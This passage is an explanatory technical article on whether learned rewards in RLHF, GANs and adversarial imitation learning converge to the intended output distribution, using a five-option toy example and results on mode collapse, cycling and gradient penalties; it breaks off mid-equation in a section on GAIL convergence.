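# Do learned reward models converge to the distribution of acceptable outputs?

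## What would it mean for a learned reward to converge to the acceptable outputs?

A reward model is a learned function that scores an output, such as a paragraph of text, an image or a proposed treatment. Developers train one when people can recognise a good output but can't write down a formula for it. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a sample of a system's outputs, a reward model learns to imitate their judgements, and further training pushes the system towards outputs that score well. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) described RLHF as the central method for finetuning the leading language models of the time, including GPT-4 and Claude.

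Related methods get their scores from other sources. Adversarial training uses scores from a discriminator, a classifier that learns to tell real examples from generated ones. A decision-support system recommends an action that an expert may accept, change or reject, and the expert's past decisions can serve as the training signal.

A model can converge to the acceptable outputs in several senses, and any of these methods can achieve one without achieving another.

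### A score is not yet a distribution

For a given input, the base model (the model before reward training) and the policy (the model being trained) each assign a probability to every possible output. A reward model instead assigns scores that are not probabilities. They can be negative and need not sum to one, and a score of 0.9 does not determine how often the policy should produce that output.

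Suppose a decision-support system can make five recommendations in some case. The numbers in this example come from an abstract toy problem in Dymetman (2026), *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*. The base model gives the five options probabilities of 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25. An expert would accept any of options 1 to 3 and reject options 4 and 5. A reward model that has learned this perfectly gives the options scores of 1, 1, 1, 0 and 0.

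Dividing each score by the total gives each acceptable option a probability of one third. Exponentiating the scores before dividing gives each acceptable option about 0.27 and each unacceptable one about 0.10, so the system would recommend an unacceptable option about a fifth of the time. Multiplying the scores by the base probabilities and rescaling gives the five options probabilities of 0.20, 0.44, 0.36, 0 and 0. All three distributions come from the same reward, using different rules to turn scores into probabilities. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, treat the choice of rule as a separate modelling decision, with exponentiating as the standard rule but not the only one.

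Maximising the average score does not single out one policy either. Every policy that avoids options 4 and 5 has an average score of 1, whether it spreads its recommendations over the other three or always picks option 2. Dymetman points out that a yes-or-no reward has infinitely many optimal policies.

### Three separate questions

**Does the reward estimate converge as labels accumulate, and to what?** An acceptance label records whether a person accepted or rejected one output. The acceptance probability is the chance that the relevant judge accepts that output for that input. With five options and many independent labels on each, the share of acceptances for each option approaches its acceptance probability. Real reward models must also score outputs that nobody has labelled, and for those outputs convergence is not guaranteed. Casper and colleagues note that many different reward functions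 can fit the same feedback even with unlimited data.

What a learned reward converges to also depends on the form of the feedback. In an example from Casper and colleagues, an evaluator always values actions of type A at 1, but values actions of type B at 10 in 40% of cases and at 0 in the rest, where the evaluator overlooks their merit. A wins most head-to-head comparisons even though B's average value is 4, and collecting more comparisons would only make this wrong ranking more certain.

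**Which distribution does the training objective target?** The target distribution is what a training method would produce if it worked perfectly. In RLHF, training usually includes a penalty for moving away from the base model. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) shows that the target then depends on the reward, the base model, and the type and strength of the penalty. The objective can therefore have an unwanted target even when the reward estimate is perfect.

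**Does training reach the target?** Korbak and colleagues separate choosing a target from approximating it, since either can go wrong alone. Dymetman distinguishes two ways the approximation can fail. The policy may be unable to represent the target, or gradient-based training may follow a bad path and miss a target the policy could represent.

If a system always recommends option 2, that alone doesn't show what went wrong. The reward model may have learned that only option 2 is acceptable, the target distribution may put nearly all its probability on option 2, or training may have failed to reach a broader target.

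### Three targets that people confuse

| | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 | Option 4 | Option 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Expert would accept | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Past approved examples | 0 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |
| Filtered model | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0 | 0 |
| Rescaled acceptance | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0 |

The expert would accept every recommendation drawn from any of the last three rows. The acceptance rate, the share of a model's outputs that the judge accepts, is therefore 100% for all three and does not distinguish between them.

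*Past approved examples* give a target based on how often each option was used. Suppose past practice used only options 2 and 3, in the ratio 55 to 45. A model that imitates the record will never recommend option 1, although the expert would accept it. This target is sensible when the aim is to reproduce practice, for instance to forecast what experts will do or to generate realistic records, and also when departing from precedent is dangerous. It is a poor measure of acceptability because it assigns zero probability to anything nobody tried. In speech, for example, Fujii, Saito and colleagues (2019) found in *HumanGAN* that listeners accepted synthetic voices outside the range of the real recordings.

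*The filtered model* is the base model conditioned on acceptance:

p(y | x, accepted) = base(y | x) · P(accepted | x, y) / Z(x)

Here x is the input, y is an output, and Z(x) is the sum of the numerator over all outputs, which equals the base model's acceptance rate. In the example Z is 0.5, so each acceptable option doubles its probability. One can sample from this distribution without any training: draw an output from the base model, discard it if the judge rejects it, and draw again. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, adopt it as the ideal target for problems where a program can check the answer, such as formal proofs. (The usual RLHF target, the tilted distribution, approaches it for yes-or-no rewards as the penalty weakens.)

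The filtered model makes sense when acceptance is a pass-or-fail constraint and the base model's relative probabilities contain useful information, such as which outputs are fluent or which options are usual. However, acceptable options that the base model rarely produces remain rare after filtering. In this example, an option that the base model produces once in a million draws would appear once in half a million.

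*Rescaled acceptance* leaves the base model out:

q(y | x) = P(accepted | x, y) / Σ P(accepted | x, y′), summing over all outputs y′

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, aim for the general version, in which probability is proportional to reward. They have in mind tasks like molecular discovery, where several candidates are about equally good and the goal is to find them all. GX-Chen and colleagues also argue for equal probability over all good outputs, which is equivalent when every output is judged either good or not.

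Rescaled acceptance depends on how we count outputs. If we split option 1 into ten wordings, each acceptable to the expert, rescaled acceptance gives option 1 ten twelfths of the total. The filtered model would still give it 0.20, as long as the base model divides the same 0.10 among the wordings. If text has no length limit, there may be infinitely many acceptable outputs, and they can't all have an equal share of the probability. Rescaled acceptance therefore suits a list of distinct outcomes much better than raw text.

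Acceptance is often a matter of degree. If the expert accepted options 1 to 3 with probabilities 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, the filtered model would be roughly (0.33, 0.48, 0.20, 0, 0), and the acceptance probabilities rescaled to sum to 1 would be (0.50, 0.33, 0.17, 0, 0). The expert would accept 64% of recommendations drawn from the first distribution and 70% from the second, but 90% if the model always recommended option 1. Matching either distribution is therefore a different goal from maximising acceptance.

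Sometimes the second goal is the right one. Korbak and colleagues concede that in tasks like translation or summarisation there is a case for caring only about the single best output. But they argue that a full distribution lets one measure the model's uncertainty, and that the single most probable output is often poor. For a tool that shows an expert one recommendation per case, the argument for caring only about the best output is probably stronger, at least until the expert asks for an alternative.

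### Two directions of mismatch

The usual measure of difference between distributions is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it has two directions. Write t for the target and π for the policy:

forward KL(t ‖ π) = Σ t(y) · log[ t(y) / π(y) ]

reverse KL(π ‖ t) = Σ π(y) · log[ π(y) / t(y) ]

Forward KL averages over the target's outputs, so it penalises a policy for missing some of them. Reverse KL averages over the policy's own outputs and penalises it for putting probability on outputs the target rarely produces. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that ordinary supervised training on examples minimises forward KL, while reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises reverse KL.

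With the filtered model as target, and natural logarithms, three policies compare as follows.

| Policy | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| The untrained base model | 0.69 | infinite |
| Always option 2 | infinite | 0.82 |
| (0.001, 0.500, 0.499, 0, 0) | 0.89 | 0.22 |

The base model gives some probability to every acceptable option, but it also gives some to options 4 and 5, where the target is zero. Any probability there makes reverse KL infinite. Always recommending option 2 avoids the unacceptable options but omits two acceptable ones. The last policy almost never recommends option 1, but this barely increases its reverse KL.

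*TMPO* (2026), a paper on training image generators, puts this more strongly, claiming that under reverse KL a policy can collapse to a single mode without penalty. Each missing output does contribute zero to the reverse KL, but its probability has to move to the remaining outputs, and their terms bring the sum to 0.82 here. The paper also uses Pinsker's inequality to show that a forward KL below δ keeps every output's probability within √(δ/2) of the target. The inequality applies to reverse KL too, so a small enough reverse KL gives the same guarantee. The choice of direction matters when the policy cannot get close to the target.

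KL divergence also gives the filtered model its claim to be the natural target. For any distribution q that contains only acceptable outputs, Dymetman shows that

KL(q ‖ base) = KL(q ‖ filtered) + log(1/Z)

The last term is the same for every q, and the term before it is zero only when q is the filtered model. The filtered model is therefore the closest to the base model of all the distributions that the expert would always accept. In the example, its distance from the base model is 0.69, compared with 0.75 for equal thirds.

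### Names for what goes wrong

*Mode collapse* is concentration on a few outputs when the target distribution contains many. (A mode is a peak of a distribution, or loosely a cluster of similar outputs.) According to Sinha and colleagues, researchers first observed it in generative adversarial networks. Whether a policy has collapsed depends on the target. For example, a system that recommends options 2 and 3 in the ratio 55 to 45 has lost part of the filtered model's distribution but matches past practice exactly. Concentration is not always bad. Casper and colleagues argue that an assistant that is 90% sure of a "yes" should answer "probably" every time, rather than "yes" nine times in ten and "no" once. Collapse is harmful when the preference is about the distribution itself, as with gender balance.

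*Coverage* is the share of the target's probability that falls on outputs the policy still produces reasonably often. If that means at least once in a hundred draws, a policy that always recommends option 2 covers 0.44 of the filtered model, and the last policy in the table above covers 0.80. Other papers use the word differently. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) uses it for the probability that a pre-trained model places on high-quality responses, and argues that later training needs this coverage to succeed. Kruszewski and colleagues use it for the chance that at least one of many attempts is correct. By that measure, a policy that always recommends option 2 scores perfectly in this case. Its narrowness would show only across many cases, including some that can be solved only by a rare route.

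*Non-convergence* means that training cycles or drifts and never settles at the solution. A policy might favour option 2 for a while, then option 3, then option 2 again. Pooling outputs from several stages of training would then make the policy look more varied than any single version of it is. The risk grows when the reward model and policy train together, because the reward model then learns from the policy's outputs.

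*Misspecification* means that no setting of the model's parameters can represent the target. The running example avoids this problem because its policy has a free probability for each of the five options, so it can represent every target in the table. Dymetman builds a small misspecified example in which the outputs are strings of three symbols and a checker accepts those whose first and last symbols match. The policy chooses each symbol based only on the one before it, so it cannot use the first symbol when choosing the third. It therefore cannot reproduce the filtered model, though it can produce the same acceptable string every time.

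A reward model uses a single score to represent the preferences of people who disagree. In the RLHF projects that Casper and colleagues reviewed, annotators agreed with one another or with the researchers only 63% to 77% of the time.

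## Does adversarial training converge to the data it imitates?

Adversarial training avoids disagreement between annotators because its discriminator learns from real examples instead. In the running example, the target is the row of past approved examples. A generative adversarial network (GAN) converges to the data in theory but often doesn't in practice, and we can see why in very small cases.

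### How the game works

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced the method in *Generative Adversarial Nets*. Two neural networks train against each other. The generator G turns random noise z into an output G(z). The discriminator D gives any output x a score D(x) between 0 and 1, which estimates the probability that x is real. Both networks train on the same quantity:

V(D, G) = average of log D(x) over real examples + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over generated ones

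V is high when real examples score near 1 and generated ones near 0. Changes to D aim to raise V, and changes to G aim to lower it. One round of training has three steps:

1. Draw a batch of noise and a batch of real examples.
2. Move D's parameters a short way up the gradient of V. Developers can repeat these two steps several times per round, but Goodfellow and colleagues did them once.
3. Draw fresh noise and move G's parameters a short way down the gradient of V.

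The generator never receives a real example. It learns only from the discriminator's gradient, which shows how a small change to an output would change its score. This signal is weak early in training because the discriminator rejects poor outputs with near certainty, and log(1 − D) is almost flat for those outputs. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore suggested training G to maximize log D(G(z)) instead, which has the same solution but a stronger gradient early on.

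### The ideal game ends at the data

Hold the generator fixed, and write p_data(x) and p_model(x) for the probabilities of output x in the data and under the generator. Each output then contributes

p_data(x) · log D(x) + p_model(x) · log(1 − D(x))

to V. If D can be any function at all, we can choose each score separately. Setting the derivative p_data/D − p_model/(1 − D) to zero gives the optimal discriminator:

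D*(x) = p_data(x) / (p_data(x) + p_model(x))

Suppose the real examples are the past approvals, (0, 0.55, 0.45, 0, 0), and the generator starts as the base model, (0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25, 0.25). The optimal discriminator scores options 2 and 3 at 0.71 and the other three at 0. Option 1, which the expert would accept, gets the same score as options 4 and 5, which the expert would reject.

Putting D* back into V gives

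V(D*, G) = −log 4 + 2 · JSD(p_data, p_model)

The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) compares each distribution with an equal mixture of the two and averages the two KL divergences. It is zero only when the distributions are identical. The lowest possible value of V(D*, G) is therefore −log 4, or about −1.39, and only a generator that matches the data exactly attains it. The discriminator then scores every output at 1/2. In the example, the value at the start is −0.84. (Adversarial imitation learning plays the same game with an expert's behaviour as the real examples.)

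Goodfellow and colleagues also proved that training reaches this optimum under certain conditions. For any fixed discriminator, V is linear in the generator's probabilities. V(D*, G) is the maximum of these linear functions for each G, so it is convex. It also has a single minimum, which small enough downhill steps will reach.

The proof assumes that both networks have unlimited capacity, that the discriminator reaches its optimum before every generator update, and that the averages run over the true data distribution. It also assumes that training adjusts the generator's probabilities directly, whereas real training adjusts parameters, each of which shifts many probabilities at once. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged this difference and relied on the good performance of neural networks in practice.

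### Limited data and limited discriminators

A real dataset is a finite sample. If the discriminator has unlimited capacity, the theorem applies to the sample instead of the distribution it was drawn from, and the ideal generator reproduces only the training examples.

*Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) shows how poorly a finite sample can represent the distribution it was drawn from. The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) between a high-dimensional Gaussian (a bell-shaped distribution) and a finite sample from it is log 2, the maximum possible. Judged by its JSD from the sample, a generator that matched the Gaussian perfectly would therefore get the worst possible score, while one that had memorised the sample would get a perfect score.

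Real discriminators have a limited number of parameters, which helps with this problem but creates another. Arora and colleagues define the *neural net distance* between two distributions as, roughly, the largest difference in average score that any discriminator of a given size can produce. They prove that, for discriminators with p parameters, a sample of about p/ε² examples (ignoring constants and logarithmic factors) is within ε of the full distribution. This is because there are a limited number of meaningfully different discriminators of that size, so a large enough sample gives nearly the right average score for all of them at once. A generator that does well on the training sample will therefore also do well on the full distribution, by this measure.

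However, the same theorem means that if a generator produced only those p/ε² outputs, no discriminator of that size could distinguish it from the full target by more than ε. More real examples wouldn't help, because the limit comes from the discriminator's capacity.

Something similar happens in a simpler case, where a discriminator always gives options 2 and 3 the same score. A generator that always recommends option 2 then gets the same average score as the past approvals, and no gradient moves it towards option 3.

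The theorem shows only that a narrow generator can pass, not that training will produce one. A narrow generator can also have many distinct outputs. With a million parameters and ε = 0.1, p/ε² is 100 million outputs, so the theorem alone does not explain a generator that repeats a handful of images. However, Arora and colleagues cite follow-up experiments that found a lack of diversity in practice. These experiments used the birthday test, which estimates the number of distinct outputs from how often near-duplicates appear.

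*On the Discrimination-Generalization Tradeoff in GANs* (2017) gives a more optimistic result. It shows that even a modest class of discriminators can give a distance that is zero only when the two distributions are identical, provided that weighted sums of the discriminators can approximate any bounded continuous function. It also argues that several practical GANs already use discriminator classes rich enough to do this and small enough to generalise from a sample. The two results are compatible because only a distance of exactly zero identifies the target, and real training at best gets the distance below some small ε.

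With limited networks, the game may also have no equilibrium, meaning no pair of parameter settings that neither side can improve on alone. Arora and colleagues compare this to rock-paper-scissors, where every fixed choice loses to some other choice. They prove that an approximate equilibrium exists if the generator is a mixture of enough networks. In their experiments, a mixture of five generators and five discriminators raised the Inception Score, an automated measure of image quality and variety, from 7.16 to 7.72. A single pair with five times as many parameters reached only 7.34. But the proof guarantees only that the discriminator cannot separate the mixture from the data, so the mixture may still leave out much of the target distribution.

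### Why training can circle the solution

Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, studied a GAN with one parameter per network, which they called the Dirac-GAN. All the real data sit at the number 0. The generator always outputs a single number θ, and the discriminator is a straight line through the origin, D(x) = ψx. Scores here can be any number, and a higher score means "more likely generated", the reverse of the convention above. The training objective is

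L(θ, ψ) = f(ψθ) + f(0), with f(t) = −log(1 + e^(−t))

The discriminator's updates raise L by changing ψ, and the generator's updates lower it by changing θ. The only equilibrium is θ = 0 and ψ = 0.

Data and capacity are not problems in this example. The generator can match the data exactly, more data would not help, and a straight-line discriminator is enough to recover the JSD up to constants. The remaining problem is that the discriminator is not optimal at every step. No optimal slope exists unless θ = 0, because a steeper line always separates the two points better.

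Suppose training starts at θ = 1 with a flat discriminator. The slope ψ becomes positive, which moves θ down towards its target of 0. But ψ keeps rising while θ is positive, so it is steepest when θ reaches 0, and θ overshoots. Once θ is negative, ψ falls and eventually turns negative, which moves θ back up until it overshoots again.

Near the equilibrium, the derivative of f is about f′(0) = 1/2. If both parameters take simultaneous steps of size h, then

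θ_new = θ − (h/2)ψ

ψ_new = ψ + (h/2)θ

When we square and add these, the cross terms cancel:

θ_new² + ψ_new² = (1 + h²/4)(θ² + ψ²)

With h = 0.1, each step multiplies the distance from equilibrium by √1.0025, an increase of about 0.125%. One lap around the equilibrium takes about 126 steps. After 1,000 steps, or roughly eight laps, the distance has grown about 3.5-fold.

Smaller steps slow this growth but don't reverse it. With h = 0.01, the same eight laps take 10,000 steps, and the distance grows by about 13%. In the limit of infinitely small steps, θ² + ψ² stays constant, and the parameters circle forever.

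The eigenvalues of the linearised game show the same behaviour. The real part of an eigenvalue gives the speed of movement towards or away from the equilibrium, and the imaginary part gives the speed of rotation around it. The Dirac-GAN's eigenvalues are ±f′(0)i, or ±i/2 here, so the parameters rotate around the equilibrium without approaching it. Mescheder and colleagues found stable cycles when the two networks were updated alternately instead of simultaneously.

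Rosca, Wu and colleagues (2021) analysed the effect of finite steps more generally in *Discretization Drift in Two-Player Games*. In a game like this one, where one side's gain is the other's loss, simultaneous finite steps act like an extra term in each network's loss that favours making the other network's gradient larger. This effect can make a stable equilibrium unstable, which does not happen in the same way when a single model trains alone. In one of their two-parameter games, with a step size of 0.2, simultaneous updates diverged, while alternating updates settled.

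The problem in the one-parameter case may also arise in large GANs. Nagarajan and Kolter had earlier proved that training converges locally, under some conditions, when the data and the generator's outputs both spread smoothly over the whole space. Mescheder and colleagues point out that images probably don't do this. Most random arrays of pixels look like noise, and realistic images occupy something like a thin surface within the space of possible arrays. The discriminator's score can then change in directions leading off that surface without changing for any real image, just as ψ can take any value without changing the score at 0.

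*The Benefits of Pairwise Discriminators for Adversarial Training* (Tong, Garipov and Jaakkola, 2020) gives a related argument for standard GANs. Once a generator matches the data perfectly, the next update moves it away unless the discriminator's score is constant across the data. The paper proposes a discriminator that takes two outputs and estimates whether they come from the same source. With a suitable loss, the generator's gradient is zero at a perfect match whatever the discriminator does, so only the generator needs to converge. But the generator still needs a good enough discriminator to reach that match.

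### Penalising the discriminator's slope

Once θ reaches 0 in the Dirac-GAN, the discriminator's score for both the real and the generated output is 0 whatever the slope, so no gradient flattens the line. Mescheder and colleagues fix this with a penalty on the discriminator's gradient at real examples, which they call R1:

R1 = (γ/2) · average of ‖∇D(x)‖² over real examples

Here γ sets the strength. In the Dirac-GAN, R1 is just (γ/2)ψ², and each discriminator update now also shrinks ψ in proportion to its size. The eigenvalues become

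−γ/2 ± √(γ²/4 − f′(0)²)

The eigenvalues have negative real parts for any positive γ, so the parameters spiral inwards if the steps are small enough. With γ = 0.2 and simultaneous steps of 0.1, the distance from equilibrium shrinks by about 0.9% a step on average, so it falls by a factor of several thousand over 1,000 steps. At γ = 1 the rotation disappears.

Unlike the KL penalty in RLHF, the gradient penalty does not change the target distribution. At equilibrium, the discriminator is flat around the data, so the penalty is zero.

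Whether training converges depends on the form of the penalty. A popular earlier method, WGAN-GP, pushes the size of the discriminator's gradient towards 1 instead of 0, so the discriminator keeps a slope even after the generator has matched the data. Mescheder and colleagues found that WGAN-GP does not converge on the Dirac-GAN. Adding random noise to the data does restore convergence.

Mescheder and colleagues extended the result from the toy example to general GANs, but only locally. Their theorem requires that the generator can represent the data, that the discriminator can detect any departure from it, and that training starts close enough to the solution. It does not cover training from a random starting point. Still, in their experiments on image datasets that included all 1,000 ImageNet categories, training with the R1 penalty was stable, while training without it soon led to mode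 collapse.

### Collapse, cycling and forgetting

Mode collapse describes a model's outputs at one moment, while cycling is how they change over time. The Dirac-GAN cycles but cannot collapse, because its target is a single point, whereas a generator that settles permanently on option 2 has collapsed without cycling. In practice the two often occur together, and the five-option example shows how.

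Suppose the past approvals are the data, each network responds fully to the other in turn, and the discriminator's scores for options 1, 4 and 5 stay at 0. Against a fixed discriminator, the generator does best by putting all its probability on the highest-scoring output. If it starts with option 2, the optimal discriminator scores that option at 0.55/1.55 = 0.35 and option 3, which the generator no longer produces, at 1. The generator then switches entirely to option 3. Option 3's score falls to 0.31, option 2's rises to 1, and the generator switches back. At every moment the generator has collapsed to a single option, although it produces both over time.

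Goodfellow and colleagues warned in 2014 that a generator trained too much against an unchanged discriminator can map many different noise values to the same output, which they called "the Helvetica scenario".

The switching continues because each discriminator learns only from the generator's current outputs. If it learned from the combined outputs of the last two versions, half option 2 and half option 3, it would score option 2 at 0.52 and option 3 at 0.47. This slight preference for option 2 is in the correct direction, since option 2 makes up 55% of the data.

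In *Catastrophic forgetting and mode collapse in GANs*, Thanh-Tung and Tran (2018) found this pattern in trained networks. (Catastrophic forgetting is the abrupt loss of what a network learned on earlier tasks when it trains on a new one.) They trained a small GAN on points from eight clusters arranged in a circle. The generated points bunched together and moved around the circle indefinitely. The discriminator's gradient had nearly the same direction at every generated point, so the points moved together instead of spreading out. The discriminator at step 3,500 classified the generated points from step 3,000 as real, so it could send the generator's points back to places they had already left.

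To test the explanation, they added a single old generated point to the discriminator's training data in a version of the Dirac-GAN with a more flexible discriminator. This nearly stopped the oscillation. Storing old outputs is impractical for images, because the number needed grows very quickly with dimension. A gradient penalty instead makes each real example a local peak of the discriminator's score. The discriminator can then reject nearby generated outputs on any side, so it has less to relearn when the generator moves.

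Collapse can also occur without forgetting, so even stable training can leave out part of the data. Thanh-Tung and Tran observed a mild case with one penalty setting. The real examples were at narrow peaks of the score, and the regions between the peaks were almost flat, so generated outputs there had hardly any gradient to follow.

### A loss that addresses both problems

Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) tackled non-convergence and missing modes together in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*. Their model, R3GAN, starts from an existing loss that scores each generated output against a real one:

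L = average of f(D(G(z)) − D(x)) over pairs of a generated output and a real example x

With the ordinary loss, a single boundary can be enough to separate real outputs from generated ones. The generator can then satisfy the loss by moving all its outputs just across that boundary, even into the same small region. The paired loss compares real outputs with generated ones in pairs, which keeps a boundary near every real example. Huang and colleagues cite earlier theory showing that the ordinary loss has exponentially many bad local minima, while the paired loss has none in which the generator misses modes.

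Gradient training can still fail to reach the minimum of a good loss surface. Huang and colleagues prove this by applying the paired loss to the Dirac-GAN. The score at the real point is always 0, so L reduces to f(ψθ), which differs from the original objective only by a constant. The gradients are therefore identical, and the parameters still circle the equilibrium at a fixed distance. To address this, R3GAN adds R1 and a matching penalty on generated outputs, R2. Either penalty is enough to prove local convergence.

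Huang and colleagues tested the combinations on StackedMNIST, a set of images that each contain three handwritten digits. The 1,000 possible digit triples are equally common, and a classifier identifies which ones the generator produces.

| Loss | Penalty | Combinations found | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired | R1 and R2 | 1,000 | 0.08 |
| Ordinary | R1 and R2 | 693 | 0.93 |
| Paired | R1 only | training diverged | – |
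| Ordinary | R1 only | training diverged | – |

The ordinary loss did worse than its count of 693 combinations suggests. If the generator had produced all 693 equally often, its reverse KL would have been 0.37. The measured value was 0.93, which matches an even spread over only about 400 combinations, so the generator also produced many of the 693 rarely. By the same calculation, the paired loss matches an even spread over about 925.

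The two failed runs show that a local convergence guarantee does not ensure that training will converge. R1 alone is enough for the proof, but training with R1 alone diverged early. For the paired loss, varying the penalty's strength from 0.1 to 100 did not help. Huang and colleagues explain that early in training, the generator's outputs are far from the data, where a penalty on real examples has little effect on the discriminator. In the failed runs, the discriminator's gradient on generated outputs exploded.

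With an updated network design, R3GAN found all 1,000 combinations and lowered the reverse KL to 0.03. StyleGAN2, a widely used earlier GAN, found 940 and had a reverse KL of 0.42. Several other methods also found all 1,000. The count also doesn't measure variety within each combination, so a generator that produced only one image for each would still score 1,000.

Recall is a better check on natural images. It estimates the share of real images that are close to something the generator produces. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, R3GAN's recall was 0.57 and StyleGAN-XL's was 0.47, although StyleGAN-XL did slightly better on the usual measure of image quality. On ImageNet at 64 × 64 pixels, R3GAN reached 0.59, slightly below the figure of about 0.63 for many diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, without a discriminator. Huang and colleagues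 had not yet tested R3GAN on higher-resolution ImageNet or on large-scale text-to-image generation.

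## What reward is left when adversarial imitation has finished?

After training a GAN, developers usually keep the generator and discard the discriminator. In imitation learning there is more reason to keep the discriminator, because it served as the agent's reward function, and a good reward function could be used to train another agent in a new environment. Its usefulness for this depends on what it learned to distinguish.

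### From classifier to reward

Imitation learning trains a policy on records of an expert's behaviour, without a known reward. The simplest method, behavioural cloning, is supervised training on pairs of a state (the situation the agent is in) and the action the expert took there. Small errors can then lead the agent into states the expert never visited, where it makes larger errors.

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, proposed matching how often the agent and the expert visit each state-action pair over whole runs. Their method is known as GAIL. It works with the frequencies

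ρ(s, a) = π(a | s) · Σ γᵗ · P(the agent is in state s at step t), summing over all steps t

γ is a number slightly below 1 that gives later steps less weight. Only one policy produces any given set of frequencies, so an agent that matches the expert's frequencies also has the expert's policy.

The learner has only a finite record, and most state-action pairs never appear in it. Exact matching would force the agent to avoid all of them. GAIL instead penalises mismatches smoothly, using the same Jensen–Shannon divergence as a GAN. Each round has three steps:

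1. Run the current policy and record its state-action pairs.
2. Train the discriminator D to separate these pairs from the expert's.
3. Give each of the policy's pairs the reward −log(1 − D(s, a)), where D is the estimated probability that the pair came from the expert. Then use reinforcement learning to move the policy a limited distance towards higher total reward.

(Ho and Ermon define D the other way round, as the probability that the pair came from the learner.)

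On nine simulated control tasks, GAIL nearly always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. For a simulated humanoid, it matched the expert at every dataset size, while behavioural cloning never exceeded 60%. But behavioural cloning needed less expert data on a reaching task. These scores measure task success, so they don't show how closely the frequencies matched.

### A perfect match leaves nothing to rank

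As in a GAN, once the policy visits each state-action pair as often as the expert does, the best discriminator outputs 1/2 for every pair they visit, so all these pairs earn the same reward of 0.69. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) conclude in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that GAIL's discriminator is unsuitable as a reward.

Stopping earlier doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the past approvals from the running example are the expert's record, with options 2 and 3 in the ratio 55 to 45, and the policy recommends only those two options. The best discriminator's scores then depend on the policy's current habits:

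| Policy's share of option 2 | Score for option 2 | Score for option 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.41 | 0.69 |
| 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.39 |
| 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The discriminator gives higher scores to options the policy underuses. These scores help correct that policy, but they are not a ranking of the options. Options 1, 4 and 5 appear in neither the record nor the policy's recommendations, so the policy can match the record perfectly whatever scores those options receive.

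GAIL can also include a bonus for randomness, which makes the ideal policy slightly more random than the expert. The discriminator then still scores some actions slightly higher than others, and this difference offsets the bonus. Ho and Ermon used no such bonus on eight of their nine tasks.

### Building a reward into the discriminator

Fu and colleagues wanted a reward that would survive training. Their method, adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), restricts the discriminator to the form

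D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s))

The program fills in π(a | s), the policy's probability for the action, and training adjusts only f. At the ideal solution D is still 1/2 everywhere, but this now requires exp(f) to equal the expert's probability for the action, π_E(a | s). The learned function is therefore f = log π_E(a | s), which still ranks actions.

In the running example, f is log 0.55 = −0.60 for option 2 and log 0.45 = −0.80 for option 3. A new policy trained to maximise f plus an entropy bonus (a reward for randomness) would reproduce the 55 to 45 split, while one trained on f alone would always recommend option 2. f is minus infinity for the other three options because AIRL recovers how often the expert chose each option, not whether the expert would accept it.

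When decisions come in sequence, f has another limitation. It equals the *advantage* of each action, or how much better the action is than the expert's usual behaviour from that state, and this depends on the training environment. For example, if the way around a wall in a maze was on the left during training, f still rewards going left after the wall is moved and only the right side is open.

This is part of a general ambiguity. Take any function Φ of the state and change the reward to

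r′ = r + γΦ(next state) − Φ(current state)

The added terms cancel over a whole run, except for one that depends on the starting state. Every policy's total reward therefore changes by the same amount, and the best policy stays the same. We cannot distinguish r from r′ using demonstrations from one environment, although the two can favour different behaviour if the environment changes.

To remove the ambiguity, Fu and colleagues split f into a reward g(s) that depends only on the state and a separate term that absorbs Φ. They prove that g then equals the true reward up to a constant under these conditions:

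- The true reward depends only on the state.
- The environment is deterministic.
- A chain connects any two states, where each neighbouring pair in the chain can follow in one step from some common state.
- The expert is optimal in a particular noisy sense, choosing each action with probability proportional to the exponential of its long-run value.

The last condition fixes the scale of the reward. If the real expert chose more randomly than that condition specifies, the method would infer a weaker reward.

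In a small test with 16 states, the state-only version recovered the true reward, and training on the recovered reward still produced optimal behaviour after the researchers changed the environment's transitions. The unrestricted version did only slightly better than random there. In a harder test, they disabled two legs of a simulated four-legged robot. Trained on the state-only reward, the robot learned to crawl forwards and scored 130, compared with −59 for a policy transferred from GAIL and 316 for training on the true reward.

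The restriction can also lower performance. On a running task with no change of environment, the state-only version scored 892 and the unrestricted version scored 1,840. For a decision-support system that makes one recommendation per case, a state-only reward depends only on the case, so it gives all five options the same score and cannot rank them. Without the restriction, if the expert chooses options with probability proportional to exp(reward), the record identifies differences in reward between options within a case but not between cases.

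### When the policy provably reaches the expert

The argument so far assumes that training reaches the ideal solution. In general, theory guarantees only that GAIL reaches a stationary point, where small changes to the policy don't improve it but a distant policy may be better. Guan, Xu and Liang (2020), in *When Will Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning Algorithms Attain Global Convergence*, list two earlier exceptions. One covers linear systems with linear rewards. The other covers very wide neural networks in a roughly linear setting, and guarantees only that training reaches a neighbourhood of the solution.

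Guan and colleagues prove global convergence for a broader class of problems, using this objective:

F(θ, α) = V(expert, r_α) − V(policy θ, r_α) − ψ(α)

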